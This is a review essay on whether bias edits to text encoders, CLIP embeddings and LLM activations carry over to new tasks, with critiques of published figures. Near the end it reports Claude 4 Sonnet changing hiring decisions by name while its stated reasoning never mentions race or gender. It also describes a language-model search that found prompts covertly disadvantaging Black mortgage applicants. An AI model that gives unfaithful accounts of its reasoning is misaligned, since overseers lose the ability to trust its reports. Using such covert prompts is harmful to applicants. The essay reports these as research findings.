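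Search encoders often score documents about men higher than equivalent ones about women. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026) traced this difference to the input embeddings and then to a few late attention heads, which also carry information about matching words. Steering the embeddings evened out the scores, but the effect was not specific to gender.

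A neutral encoder may also be the wrong target if the system around it is biased. *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (2025) examines systems in which an encoder finds documents and a language model answers questions from them. The answers' bias rose linearly with the encoder's, so bias clearly does transfer here. But the answers were still biased when the encoder was neutral, and removing that bias usually required an encoder biased in the opposite direction from the language model.

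*GRADIEND* (2025) comes closest to the original question. It describes a method that changes a model's weights to reduce gender bias, and tests it before and after fine-tuning on a small pronoun task. When fine-tuning came after debiasing, GPT-2 lost the benefit but DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, kept it. For most of the other models, fine-tuning on this task reduced the measured bias by itself, and the method added little. This is limited evidence because it comes from one task with a mild effect.

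### When the benefit has carried over

Freezing the encoder prevents fine-tuning from undoing an edit, but it doesn't always give the fairest classifier. Jin and colleagues tried freezing their penalised encoders before training on the second task. When they transferred an encoder from Stormfront to Gab, freezing reduced the false positive score from 12.2 to 7.8 but lowered F1 by 4.5 points. From Gab to Stormfront, accuracy on the harmless news sentences fell from 81 to 65 percent, and the share of harmless tweets flagged rose from 19 to 35 percent. They suggest that a frozen encoder has too little flexibility for the new task and so relies on crude cues. A penalty during training also lacks LEACE's guarantee for linear heads.

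In all the clear successes, the attribute debiased in the encoder was also the one tested after fine-tuning. Removing a direction for sex gives no reason to expect less bias by race. Debiasing an encoder for several attributes at once is possible but unreliable. Jin and colleagues trained an encoder on Gab and tweets, and the models fine-tuned from it were less biased against both group names and African American English. When they used Stormfront instead of Gab, the benefit for group names mostly disappeared. When they added gender as a third source of bias, one version of the method failed to learn coreference properly in five of six runs.

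Whether debiasing survives probably depends most on the fine-tuning data. *Towards Understanding Task-agnostic Debiasing Through the Lenses of Intrinsic Bias and Forgetfulness* (2024) argues that when these data are biased, the finished model will at best be about as biased as the debiased encoder it started from. Strongly skewed labels can make it much more biased, as happened with the new heads in Orgad and colleagues' experiment. Debiasing the encoder is most likely to help when the fine-tuning data contain little about the group in question, as with the deleted identity terms.

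A customer with skewed data can also apply the edit after fine-tuning, which *GRADIEND* recommends so that training doesn't overwrite it. This normally requires a separate edit for each fine-tuned model. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) reports a possible shortcut for generative models, in which debiasing weights computed on a base model still worked when added to its instruction-tuned version.

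## Do debiased image embeddings stay fair on tasks they were not edited for?

Many users of image encoders never fine-tune them. A frozen encoder can't pick up new biases from a customer's labels, but it also keeps every bias it already has. *Is Fairness Only Metric Deep?* (Dullerud et al., 2022) studied encoders trained to give similar images nearby embeddings, and found that gaps between groups in the embeddings persisted in classifiers built on them, even when the classifiers' training data were balanced. A likely reason for this also applies to newer encoders. An encoder trained on few images of women may give smiling and unsmiling women almost the same embedding, and then no classifier built on it can tell them apart. Deleting information about sex wouldn't help, because deletion can't add distinctions that the embedding lacks.

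When a gap between groups comes from sensitive information in the embedding, editing the embedding can narrow it. Researchers often report that their edit "transfers", but they use the word for three different results: the edit narrows gaps on a new dataset, it narrows gaps on a new task, or it keeps accuracy high on unrelated tasks. The third result is not evidence of fairness, because an edit that changed nothing would also preserve accuracy.

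### How CLIP compares images with captions

Most of the experiments use CLIP, which has an image encoder and a text encoder that produce embeddings of the same size, scaled to length one. OpenAI trained the encoders on 400 million captioned images, as Ali, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023) explain in *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision*. Training moves the embeddings of an image and its caption closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. The similarity of an image and a caption is the dot product of their embeddings, which equals the cosine of the angle between them because both have length one.

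This similarity score is used for both classification and search. To classify a photograph, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a doctor", and CLIP picks the class whose caption is most similar to the image. The caption embeddings replace a trained classification head. Jung, Jang and Wang, in *A Unified Debiasing for Vision-Language Model across Modalities and Tasks*, describe how stereotypes enter when CLIP classifies images this way. To search a collection, CLIP ranks the photographs by their similarity to the query. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion use only CLIP's text encoder, whose output guides what they generate.

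An exaggerated example shows how one edit affects all three uses. The first coordinate is positive for doctors and negative for nurses, and the second is positive for women and negative for men. The caption "doctor" has the embedding (0.6, −0.8) and "nurse" has (−0.6, 0.8), which reflect a stereotype. A photograph of a male doctor has (0.6, −0.8) and one of a female doctor has (0.6, 0.8). The man's similarity to "doctor" is 1. The woman's is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28, and her similarity to "nurse" is 0.28, so CLIP classifies her as a nurse and a search for doctors ranks her last. A generator given the embedding of "doctor" will tend to draw men.

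If the supplier deletes the second coordinate from the captions, both doctors have a similarity of 0.36 to "doctor" and −0.36 to "nurse". The classification is correct, the search ranks them equally and the generator receives no gender information. Deleting the coordinate from the photographs instead gives the same similarities but doesn't affect the generator, which never receives the photographs.

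Real systems usually scale the edited vectors back to length one, which can undo part of a linear guarantee. Suppose that after an edit every man has the embedding (1, 1), half of the women have (0, 1) and the other half have (2, 1). Men and women have the same average embedding, so the embedding linearly guards sex. After rescaling, the first coordinate averages 0.71 for men and 0.45 for women. Rescaling a photograph's embedding can change its rank in a search, though not which caption suits it best.

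### Why no edit was best at everything in 2023

Ali and colleagues tested CLIP and an open-source counterpart on classification, search and captioning, using ten datasets, with gender and race as the sensitive attributes. They compared three edits:

- CLIP-clip deletes the coordinates that share the most information with the attribute.
- Prompt learning adds a few trained vectors to a query, so that an adversary can't guess gender from the similarities.
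- Fair PCA compresses the embedding so that it has no covariance with the attribute.

Fair PCA did very well on most of the tasks and lost little accuracy, but the methods' effectiveness varied by task. As CLIP-clip deleted more coordinates, it reduced gaps more but also lost more accuracy on tasks unrelated to gender. The ranking of the three methods is now of historical interest.

The tasks call for different kinds of fairness. Suppose a collection holds photographs of 70 male and 30 female doctors, and someone asks for ten. About seven should show men if the results should be independent of gender, but only five if men and women should be equally represented. Removing gender from the embeddings is meant to produce the seven-to-three split. To get five of each, Ali and colleagues used a simple baseline that searches once for female doctors and once for male doctors, then takes half the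 results from each search. This method needs the gender information that the edit would remove, so a supplier who edits the embeddings for everyone prevents customers from using it to get balanced results.

### Replacing coordinates or deleting directions

Jung and colleagues' method, selective feature imputation for debiasing (SFID), applies the same recipe to all of CLIP's uses:

1. Train a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict the attribute from the embedding. Select the coordinates it relies on most, for example 100 of 512.
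2. Find the people whose attribute the forest predicts with low confidence, and average their values on those coordinates.
3. Overwrite the selected coordinates in every embedding with these averages.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* that the attribute isn't stored in a few coordinates. Their method, Subspace Projection Debiasing (SPD), uses INLP to find several directions that predict the attribute, deletes them, and then adds back the low-confidence people's average along those directions. This average is the same for everyone, so it can't reveal anyone's group, and it keeps the embeddings closer to their usual range. With one version of CLIP, adding it raised classification accuracy from 50.2 to 51.4 percent.

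Both edits were tested on CLIP embeddings of FairFace, a set of portraits labelled by gender, race and age. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time for gender, 14 percent for race and 11 percent for age.

| Edit | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 71.4% | 60.2% |
| SFID for gender, 100 coordinates | 94.0% | 71.3% | 59.9% |
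| SPD for gender, 5 directions | 67.7% | 71.5% | 60.1% |
| SPD for gender, 10 directions | 59.3% | 71.5% | 59.8% |
| SPD for age, 5 directions | 94.0% | 69.6% | 30.0% |
| SPD for age, 10 directions | 55.5% | 30.8% | 29.6% |

SFID overwrote 100 of the embedding's 512 coordinates, but the best linear probe's accuracy at predicting gender fell only from 94.7 to 94.0 percent. If gender were spread evenly over the coordinates with independent, normally distributed noise, overwriting any 100 of them would lower the accuracy to about 92.6 percent. The remaining coordinates must therefore largely repeat what the overwritten ones contained about gender.

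SPD hid far more, but the last row shows that it can also damage information the supplier meant to keep. Deleting ten directions for age hid gender even better than deleting ten directions for gender did, and it also removed most of the information about race.

Zhao and colleagues' other two objections to SFID are weaker. They report that the 100 most important coordinates for different attributes overlap, so editing for one attribute disturbs the others. But age and race shared 20 coordinates, and two random sets of 100 would share 19.5 on average. Only gender's overlaps with age (31) and race (37) exceed chance. They also found that the important coordinates for gender change from one dataset to another. Of the top 50 on FairFace, 24 were also in the top 50 on FACET, a set of photographs of people at work. This is about five times the overlap expected by chance, though perfect transfer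 would require all 50 to match.

### The same edits on occupations and search

The next experiments change both the dataset and the task, since FACET and the search dataset Flickr30K contain everyday scenes instead of portraits. Zhao and colleagues used five directions throughout. In classification, CLIP chose among 52 occupations. In search, they made the captions gender-neutral and compared the shares of men and women in the top 100 results with their shares in the collection. The skew is the absolute value of the logarithm of the ratio between those shares, taken for the gender where it is larger. XVLM is another image-text model.

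| Model | Occupation gap: unedited | SFID | SPD | Search skew: unedited | SFID | SPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 11.08 | 9.63 | 9.55 | 0.188 | 0.141 | 0.118 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 11.60 | 10.15 | 9.94 | 0.172 | 0.074 | 0.070 |
| XVLM | 11.72 | 9.91 | 9.85 | 0.236 | 0.203 | 0.186 |

Both edits reduced skew on data unlike the portraits. For CLIP with ViT-B/32, typical over-representation fell from about 19 percent to about 7 percent. SPD lowered accuracy on occupations by only 0.4 to 1.4 points.

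But SPD has almost no advantage over SFID on these tasks. On occupations its advantage never exceeds 0.21 points, while the standard deviation of each figure is about 0.8. In search the differences are also smaller than the spread between runs. SFID left gender almost fully readable to a linear probe and SPD hid most of it, yet the two produced nearly the same gaps. Shen and colleagues similarly found that leakage and fairness were only weakly related in text models. There is therefore good reason to avoid replacing coordinates when the aim is to hide gender, but little reason to avoid it when the aim is fairer results from CLIP.

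The published occupation gaps of 9 to 12 are also too large to fit their stated definition. Zhao and colleagues define the gap as the demographic parity gap averaged over the 52 occupations. Each group's prediction rates add up to 100 percent, so the absolute differences between the groups add up to at most 200 points, and their average can't exceed about 3.8. The published values probably measure the difference in accuracy between men and women within each occupation, which is how the paper describes the bias in words.

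### When an edit reaches the image generator

DeAR, a 2023 method, shows that an edit can work poorly on a new use. It first trains a classifier to predict race, age and gender from image embeddings. It then trains a single linear layer whose output is added to each embedding, so that the classifier fails but the embedding stays close to the original. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, DeAR reduced the occupation gap by only 4 to 11 percent and the search skew by only 3 to 19 percent.

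Stable Diffusion XL drew ten pictures for each prompt in a test covering 83 occupations. When the prompt specified a man or a woman, the unedited system drew the wrong gender 2.4 percent of the time. With DeAR, it did so 44.6 percent of the time, and the error rates for men and women differed by 89 percentage points because it drew almost everyone as the same gender. One likely reason is that DeAR learns its correction for image embeddings, whereas the generator uses text embeddings.

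SPD did no such damage, but it also changed little. For prompts that didn't mention gender, the more common gender appeared in 83 percent of the pictures for an average occupation before the edit and 79 percent after it. A generator equally likely to show either gender would score about 62 percent, because ten random draws rarely split evenly. SPD removed roughly a fifth of the excess over that level.

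Unlike in classification, removing gender from every caption also causes a problem in image generation, because people sometimes ask for "a female doctor" and the edit would remove the gender they asked for. *Saner* (2024) avoids this by removing gender only from the embeddings of descriptions that don't mention it. Like the other methods that work on the text encoder alone, it needs no change to the generator.

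### An edit with a formula and a bound

*A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (Lian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no training and no labelled images. For a caption such as "a photo of a doctor", a language model writes several versions for each group, for example "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a masculine doctor" for men. The method averages the embeddings of each group's versions to get a prototype, and the differences between prototypes give the directions to edit. "Doctor" appears in all the versions, so it mostly cancels out in these differences. Some earlier methods deleted the prototypes themselves, which also removed part of the occupation.

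An embedding e splits into a part of length p along these directions and a part of length q at right angles to them, with p² + q² = 1. Deleting the first part and rescaling removes all the leakage in the chosen directions. It also lowers the cosine similarity between the edited embedding and the original from 1 to q, a loss of 1 − q. Lian and colleagues stop partway. Their formula shortens the attribute part from p to

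α = (E − q·√(E² − p²)) / (E² + q²), where E = p + (1 − q)/p,

and lengthens the other part so that the total length stays at one.

The formula finds the point where the share of the leakage that remains equals the share of the maximum loss that the edit incurs. When p is small, the edit changes the embedding by roughly the amount it deletes, so the loss grows with the square of the deleted share. If c is the share that remains, the condition becomes (1 − c)² = c, which gives c ≈ 0.38. As p approaches 1, c rises to 0.5. The edit therefore always leaves between 38 and 50 percent of the attribute part in place. This weakens the attribute's influence on similarities but does not achieve concept erasure, because a linear probe can still detect the shortened component.

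In the doctor example, p is 0.8 and q is 0.6, so α is 0.33. The edited caption is (0.94, −0.33) and the edited photograph of the woman is (0.94, 0.33). Her similarity to "doctor" rises from −0.28 to 0.78, while the man's stays at 1, so the difference falls from 1.28 to 0.22. If the supplier edited only the captions or only the photographs, the difference would fall only to 0.53, because the reduced gender component on one side would still be multiplied by the full component on the other. Lian and colleagues found the same pattern on Flickr30K, where the search skew was 20.3 without an edit, about 13.4 with an edit to either side alone, and 11.8 with both.

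*Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (2024) gives another reason to debias image and text embeddings together. It reports that earlier methods greatly weakened the match between images and captions, and attributes this to debiasing the two kinds of embedding unequally.

The bound limits how much any image-caption similarity can change. If the edit causes a loss of v₁ for the image and v₂ for the caption, their similarity changes by at most √(2v₁) + √(2v₂). Even when p is 0.1 for both, this allows a change of 0.12. Two captions' similarities to a photograph can easily differ by less than that, so the bound doesn't prevent CLIP from changing which caption it picks. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that the bound applies to the geometry of the embeddings, not to accuracy on a task.

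The table shows results for CLIP with ViT-L/14 and, in the last row, Stable Diffusion 2.1. For classification, the gap is the average difference in true positive rates between groups for the worst class. For generation, it is the share of the more common gender, averaged over 34 occupations and converted from the paper's measure.

| Use and data | Gap or skew: before | After | Performance: before | After |
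|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair, CelebA | 45.0 | 40.1 | 54.0 | 56.5 |
| Occupations, FACET | 49.8 | 47.5 | 70.8 | 70.7 |
| Search, COCO | 13.4 | 10.1 | 83.8 | 81.1 |
| Search, Flickr30K | 20.3 | 11.8 | 91.0 | 90.4 |
| Generation | 84% | 78% | 32.8 | 24.2 |

Performance is measured by F1 for classification, by the share of searches that return the right image in the top five, and, for generation, by an automatic score of how well pictures match prompts that specify a gender. The edit improved fairness on all three tasks, most of all in search. In generation, the match with the prompts fell by a quarter, though it was still the best among the edits tested.

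An older method that deletes the prototypes from the captions altogether also reduced the more common gender's share to 78 percent. Since even complete deletion left this much skew, most of what remains probably comes from the generator, which learned its own associations from captioned pictures. On the five worst prompts that specified a gender, complete deletion also reduced how often the pictures showed the requested gender, from 75 percent to 53 percent. Lian and colleagues' version left it at 75 percent.

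Because the directions depend on the caption, each new task reuses the procedure for computing the edit rather than the edit itself. BEND-VLM (Gerych and colleagues, 2024) goes further by editing embeddings while the system is in use, so that each query becomes equally similar to all groups. Zhao and colleagues object that this requires a separate optimisation for every query, which makes it hard to use at scale.

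### Do labelled portraits make edits transfer badly?

Lian and colleagues argue that methods fitted on labelled portraits do poorly on full-body photographs. Their clearest example is SFID, which slightly widened the average gap on FACET, from 8.9 to 9.3, and hardly changed the skew on COCO.

Their own results only partly support this. CLIP-clip, which also needs labelled data, had the lowest skew of all methods on both search datasets. The caption-based method that deletes prototypes needs no labelled data, but it did no better than the unedited model on FACET or COCO. Zhao and colleagues, using smaller versions of CLIP, found that SFID narrowed the gap on FACET by about an eighth. Whether an edit works on a new dataset seems to depend on the method and the encoder at least as much as on the source of the labels used to make it.

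### Editing without a target task

Jang, Jung and Wang (2025) argue in *Target Bias Is All You Need* that edits fitted for one task with labelled data overfit, apply to few tasks and run into legal limits on collecting sensitive data. Their alternative, ZSDebias, starts from a list of phrases about the sensitive attribute. For gender, a language model supplied 72 terms such as "uncle" and "aunt", which they combined with openings such as "portrait of". They then trained small networks on a mixed collection of photographs to split each image embedding into a neutral part and a biased part, with the biased part guided by the embedding's similarities to those phrases. Neither step uses labels for the attribute or the task.

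The *Supplementary Material of “Target Bias Is All You Need”* (2025) shows a drawback of ignoring the task. It tests the paper's own method on Waterbirds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds and the background is the misleading attribute. Background isn't a demographic attribute, but the problem has the same form. CLIP does worst on birds shown against the wrong background.

| Method | ResNet-50: worst group | Average | ViT-L/14: worst group | Average |
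|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited CLIP | 32.1% | 92.3% | 45.5% | 90.8% |
| ZSDebias | 50.0% | 72.5% | 66.6% | 84.6% |
| CLIP-clip | 58.5% | 62.7% | 15.7% | 71.1% |
| Contrastive adapter | 79.7% | 81.7% | 85.4% | 92.5% |

The contrastive adapter is a small network trained for the task on Waterbirds itself. With ViT-L/14, it beat ZSDebias by 19 points on the worst group and had higher average accuracy than the unedited model. ZSDebias improved accuracy on the worst group with both encoders, which matters to a supplier who can't train a network for every customer. But with ResNet-50 it lost 20 points of average accuracy, probably because the background is entangled with features that identify the bird. ZSDebias receives no task labels, so it can't distinguish which of those features to keep.

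CLIP-clip raised the worst group's accuracy by 26 points on one of the two encoders and lowered it by 30 on the other. A successful test of the method on one version of CLIP is therefore weak evidence that it will work on the next.

### Reusing a subspace for a second prediction

The experiments with CLIP's captions use no trained head, so they don't show whether one edit can make both the hospital's head and the bank's head fairer. The CelebA study by He and colleagues covered many pairs of labels, but it measured leakage and accuracy rather than gaps between groups.

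Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRSPLIT*, test this case directly. Their method learns during training which coordinates of an embedding to use for prediction, the Fair Space, and which to set aside, the Sensitive Space. It alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the split fixed and train the network to predict the task label from the Fair Space. Further loss terms lower the Fair Space's HSIC with the attribute, raise the Sensitive Space's, and make embeddings similar within each class or each group.
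2. Keep the network fixed and revise the split. A coordinate goes to the Fair Space if it varies less among people with the same task label than among people in the same group.

FairSplit also relies on choosing coordinates, which did not hide gender in SFID. SFID chooses from the existing coordinates of a finished encoder, whereas FairSplit trains a network to move sensitive information into some coordinates and out of others. A supplier with a frozen encoder can still use FairSplit by training a small additional network on top.

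The accompanying theorem applies to linear heads:

gap ≤ c·B·√(K·d)·√HSIC.

The gap is the largest distance between any two groups' average scores, K is the number of classes, d is the number of coordinates in the Fair Space, and B is the largest weight in the head. The constant c is at most √2 divided by the smallest group's share of the population. HSIC uses a linear kernel here, so it is the sum of the squared covariances between the Fair Space and the groups. When HSIC is zero, the theorem repeats LEACE's guarantee of equal average scores. It adds a limit on the gap when some covariance remains. As with LEACE, equal average scores don't ensure equal rates of positive decisions.

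The bound doesn't involve the task labels, so it also holds for a second customer's linear head if the people come from the same population. In tests it was 2 to 14 times the true gap. The term √d appears only because the proof replaces every weight with the largest one, though Shkabrii and colleagues take it as a reason to keep the Fair Space small. In their experiment on census records, ordinary training gave a demographic parity gap of 17.5 points with 512 coordinates and 19.8 with 32, so shrinking an embedding doesn't in itself make it fairer.

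For the transfer test, they froze three encoders: two versions of CLIP, and DINOv2, which Meta trained on images alone. They trained a small network on each to predict high cheekbones in CelebA, with sex as the sensitive attribute. They then froze that network and its split, and trained a new linear head to predict whether the person is young, without using sex labels. For comparison, they repeated the same steps without any fairness measures. Gaps are in percentage points, and the equalized odds gap is the sum of the absolute differences.

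| Frozen encoder | Parity gap: ordinary | FairSplit | Odds gap: ordinary | FairSplit | Average precision: ordinary | FairSplit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 21.4 | 9.1 | 23.6 | 4.8 | 96.5% | 93.1% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 23.4 | 12.2 | 29.4 | 8.5 | 96.6% | 93.6% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 23.5 | 9.1 | 35.3 | 7.1 | 95.2% | 90.9% |

The demographic parity gap fell by 48 to 61 percent on the new task, more than on the original task, where it fell by 43 percent with CLIP ResNet-50 and 47 percent with DINOv2. This is the best evidence in the group that an edit fitted for one prediction can make an ordinary head for another prediction fairer. The heads were newly trained, as a customer's would be.

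This evidence still comes from only one pair of tasks. Both are judgements about the same photographs of celebrities, and Shkabrii and colleagues call them related. The split also keeps coordinates that help with judging cheekbones, so it might have removed the ones a customer needs for a very different task.

A customer with a more powerful head could also undo some of the benefit. On the larger CLIP encoder, linear probes recovered sex from the Fair Space with 50 to 64 percent accuracy across four tasks, but probes with two hidden layers reached 89 to 97 percent. Shkabrii and colleagues tried non-linear heads only on the task they had trained the split for, which was predicting the attractiveness labels. The parity gap on that task fell from 53.7 to 23.1 points with a non-linear head and from 52.8 to 18.3 points with a linear one.

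The paper also uses "transfers" to mean that the same settings work on different encoders. FairSplit reduced the parity gap on attractiveness by 38 to 65 percent on five encoders without new settings, but it trained a separate edit for each one.

### Accuracy on tasks that have nothing to do with the attribute

Mohsin, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *IndicFairFace*, collected face photographs balanced by gender across India's 28 states and 8 union territories. When they searched for phrases such as "Indian person" using several versions of CLIP and similar models, five of the 36 regions supplied nearly half of the top 500 results, while Nagaland or Mizoram appeared one to three times or not at all. They used INLP to remove the directions that predict a person's region, limited the strength of this removal, and moved the edited embeddings back towards concepts such as "Indian person". Afterwards,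 the formerly dominant states each supplied 5 to 7 percent of the results.

They then ran the edited models on 35 standard classification tests. Accuracy fell by less than 1.5 percent on average. For OpenAI's CLIP with ViT-B/16, it went from 68.3 to 68.1 percent on ImageNet, which consists mostly of images of animals and objects, and rose from 46.3 to 48.5 percent on a test of facial expressions. The largest losses among the published examples were about two points.

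These figures are reassuring for a supplier, since they show that the edit didn't ruin the embedding for other users, but they are also unsurprising. An object classifier makes little use of the features that differ between faces from Gujarat and faces from Assam, so deleting a few directions that encode them should hardly affect it. Tasks that depend on faces are a harder test, and only a few of the 35 seem to do so.

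The study's one downstream test of fairness is less convincing than it looks. Mohsin and colleagues gave the models faces from 11 under-represented regions and measured whether each face was closer to "Indian candidate" or "foreign candidate". For one version of CLIP, the share classified as Indian ranged from 22 to 87 percent across regions before the edit and was 100 percent in every region after it. But every face in the test was from India, so a model that classifies everyone as Indian would get a perfect score. The step that moves embeddings towards "Indian person" makes that outcome more likely. A fair test would have included faces from other countries.

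## Can the same edits reduce bias inside generative language models?

Suppose the hospital stops fitting its own head and instead gives each résumé to a chatbot, asking it to answer "Yes" or "No" on whether to interview the applicant. A generative language model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector, called an activation, for each token at every layer. A résumé of 500 tokens in a model with 40 layers produces 20,000 activations, so there is no single embedding to edit. The model picks its answer from the last token's activation at the last layer, using a step much like a linear head with fixed weights.

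A single edit may have little effect, because each layer moves information between tokens. If the hospital removes sex from the last token's activation at layer 20, layer 21 can copy it back from the activation for "she". If the hospital edits the activation for "she" instead, earlier layers may already have copied the information elsewhere. Later layers can also change the form of the information. In the four-point example, where sex is the product of two numbers, a linear edit has nothing to remove. But the next layer can turn the product into a difference between the groups' averages, which a second edit after that layer could remove.

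Labels are also harder to use with generative models. The fitting data give each applicant's sex, but most tokens in a résumé have little to do with sex. The same model writes letters and answers medical questions, so it has no fixed task label. Methods such as SPLINCE preserve information about one task label, so it is unclear which label they should use here.

### Prompts against bias in a simulated hiring task

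Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had language models screen 111 real information technology résumés. They gave each résumé names and pronouns that suggested a Black or White, male or female applicant. The groups were therefore equally qualified, so qualifications can't explain any gap in interview rates. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, one of which warned against discrimination both for and against historically disadvantaged groups.

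With simple prompts, the instructions seemed to work, and racial gaps in the four open-weight models stayed below about 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, job locations and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the gap in Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. All the racial gaps favoured Black applicants, and the gender gaps, which were smaller, favoured women. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

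Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Their written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name and pronouns changed. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), none of the mitigation prompts worked consistently either, and asking for reasons made models up to 40 percent less likely to hire anyone.

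### Neutralizing race and gender at every layer

Karvonen and Marks's edit changes the activations while the model runs. They fitted it on a separate set of machine-written scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending. For each layer and each attribute, it works as follows:

1. Average the activations over all tokens of the prompts about each group, which gives r₁ and r₀.
2. Divide each coordinate of r₁ − r₀ by that coordinate's standard deviation, and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction u.
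3. Compute b, the midpoint between r₁·u and r₀·u.
4. Replace every activation v with v − (v·u − b)u.

This replacement applies to both race and gender, at every token and layer. Each activation then has the same component along u, whoever the applicant is. Using the midpoint keeps activations closer to their usual range than setting the component to zero, which left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

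The published formula doesn't guarantee linear guardedness, even on the data used to fit it. Suppose r₁ − r₀ is (2, 2) and the two coordinates have standard deviations of 1 and 2. Then u points along (2, 1), and after the edit the two averages still differ by (−0.4, 0.8), about a third of the original distance. LEACE avoids this by undoing the whitening after the projection.

Even so, the edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to below 1. The table shows its other effects.

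| Model | General knowledge test: before | After | Interview rate, simple prompts: before | After | Interview rate, realistic prompts: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 86.9% | 85.5% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 95.2% | 94.9% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 92.8% | 94.6% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 85.6% | 84.9% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

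Three of the four models lost about one point or less on the knowledge test. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates under realistic prompts mainly to the correction of bias, but this can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise for Gemma-3 12B in the last row. If two groups are equally large, raising one to the other's rate lifts the average by half the gap. The gaps were at most 12 points, so correcting them would raise the average by at most about 6 points, or somewhat more if the edit corrects race and gender together. The edit therefore also made Gemma-3 12B less selective. A hospital would have to check how many people the model now invites as well as whether it treats groups equally.

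The directions were found using synthetic scenarios, but they also reduced gaps on real résumés with long company descriptions. They worked even when the only clue to race was membership in a college alumni group, such as Howard's or Georgetown's. Hobbies and references to languages can also introduce bias after names are removed, according to *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026). However, both datasets involve yes-or-no decisions about people, so these results only show transfer between similar tasks.

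### An edit that failed when the prompt changed

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, got worse results with a different edit on smaller models. In Gemma 2B, they searched for a set of 500 directions along which swapping two applicants' components would change the decision in the same way as swapping their names. They then replaced each applicant's components along those directions with the average over all races, at one layer and only at the last token.

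Their bias score, which runs from 0 to 50, measures how much decisions vary when only the race suggested by the name changes. On university admissions, the edit reduced it from 13.5 to 5.8. The next table shows what happened when they took directions found on admissions and applied them to other settings.

| New setting | Bias score before | After | Acceptance rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
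| Hiring | 7.3 | 2.7 | 66% | 70% |
| Admissions, with the profile as a bulleted list | 9.5 | 3.1 | 41% | 4% |
| Admissions, with race stated | 22.3 | 4.8 | 54% | 74% |

The edit failed with the list format, where the bias score fell only because the model rejected almost everyone. The success on hiring is also weaker than it looks, since deleting 500 random directions reduced the score to 4.0. When race was stated, replacing the whole activation with an average worked about as well as replacing just the race components.

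The results may differ from Karvonen and Marks's because 500 directions fitted to one decision can capture much besides race. The format of the prompt may also matter more at the last token, because the model assembles its answer there. The two studies differ in too many other ways to tell whether these explanations are right.

### Race information behind fair decisions

A model can make equal decisions across racial groups and still represent race internally. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Gemma-3 12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.3 percent of applicants with typically White names and 27.1 percent with typically Black names. But the average difference between the two groups' activations grew to a length of about 1,200 in the second-to-last layer, then fell to about 8 in the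 last.

Adding 40 times this difference to the activations in some middle layers turned almost all approvals of White applicants into denials. Pushing the activations in the opposite direction had little effect on decisions about Black applicants. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model suppresses information that could still affect its decisions. Their evidence supports this only in part. The difference was about 1 percent of the activations' size in both the middle layers and those near the end, so its growth largely reflects the activations' own growth. A push 40 times as large is also far larger than any change produced by changing a name.

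Their experiment with prompts is more worrying in practice. They used another language model to search for instructions that would disadvantage Black applicants without mentioning race. One instruction was to look for applicants whose name and region suggest "social credibility". With that instruction, the model approved 38 percent of White applicants and 10 percent of Black applicants. Removing race from the activations might block such prompts, but Tripathy and Buckmann did not try it.

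### Editing sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, chosen from the thousands or millions it has learned. Researchers call these directions features and label each one by the text that activates it. To edit a model, they weaken or turn off the features that seem to concern race or gender.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes a rare test on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers adjusted 29 features and measured stereotyping with a question-answering test. Turning up the feature labeled "Multiple perspectives and balance" reduced the overall bias score by about 3 percent and the age bias score by 17 percent. But turning up "Gender bias awareness" increased gender bias by 10 percent and age bias by 13 percent. A feature's label describes what activates the feature and does not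 reliably predict how adjusting it will change the model's answers.

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, found a feature in Gemma-2 2B that responded to mentions of Black patients, but also of cocaine and incarceration. When they asked the model to invent patients who abuse cocaine, 88 percent were Black. Switching the feature off reduced the share to 46 percent, while an instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced it only to 64 percent.

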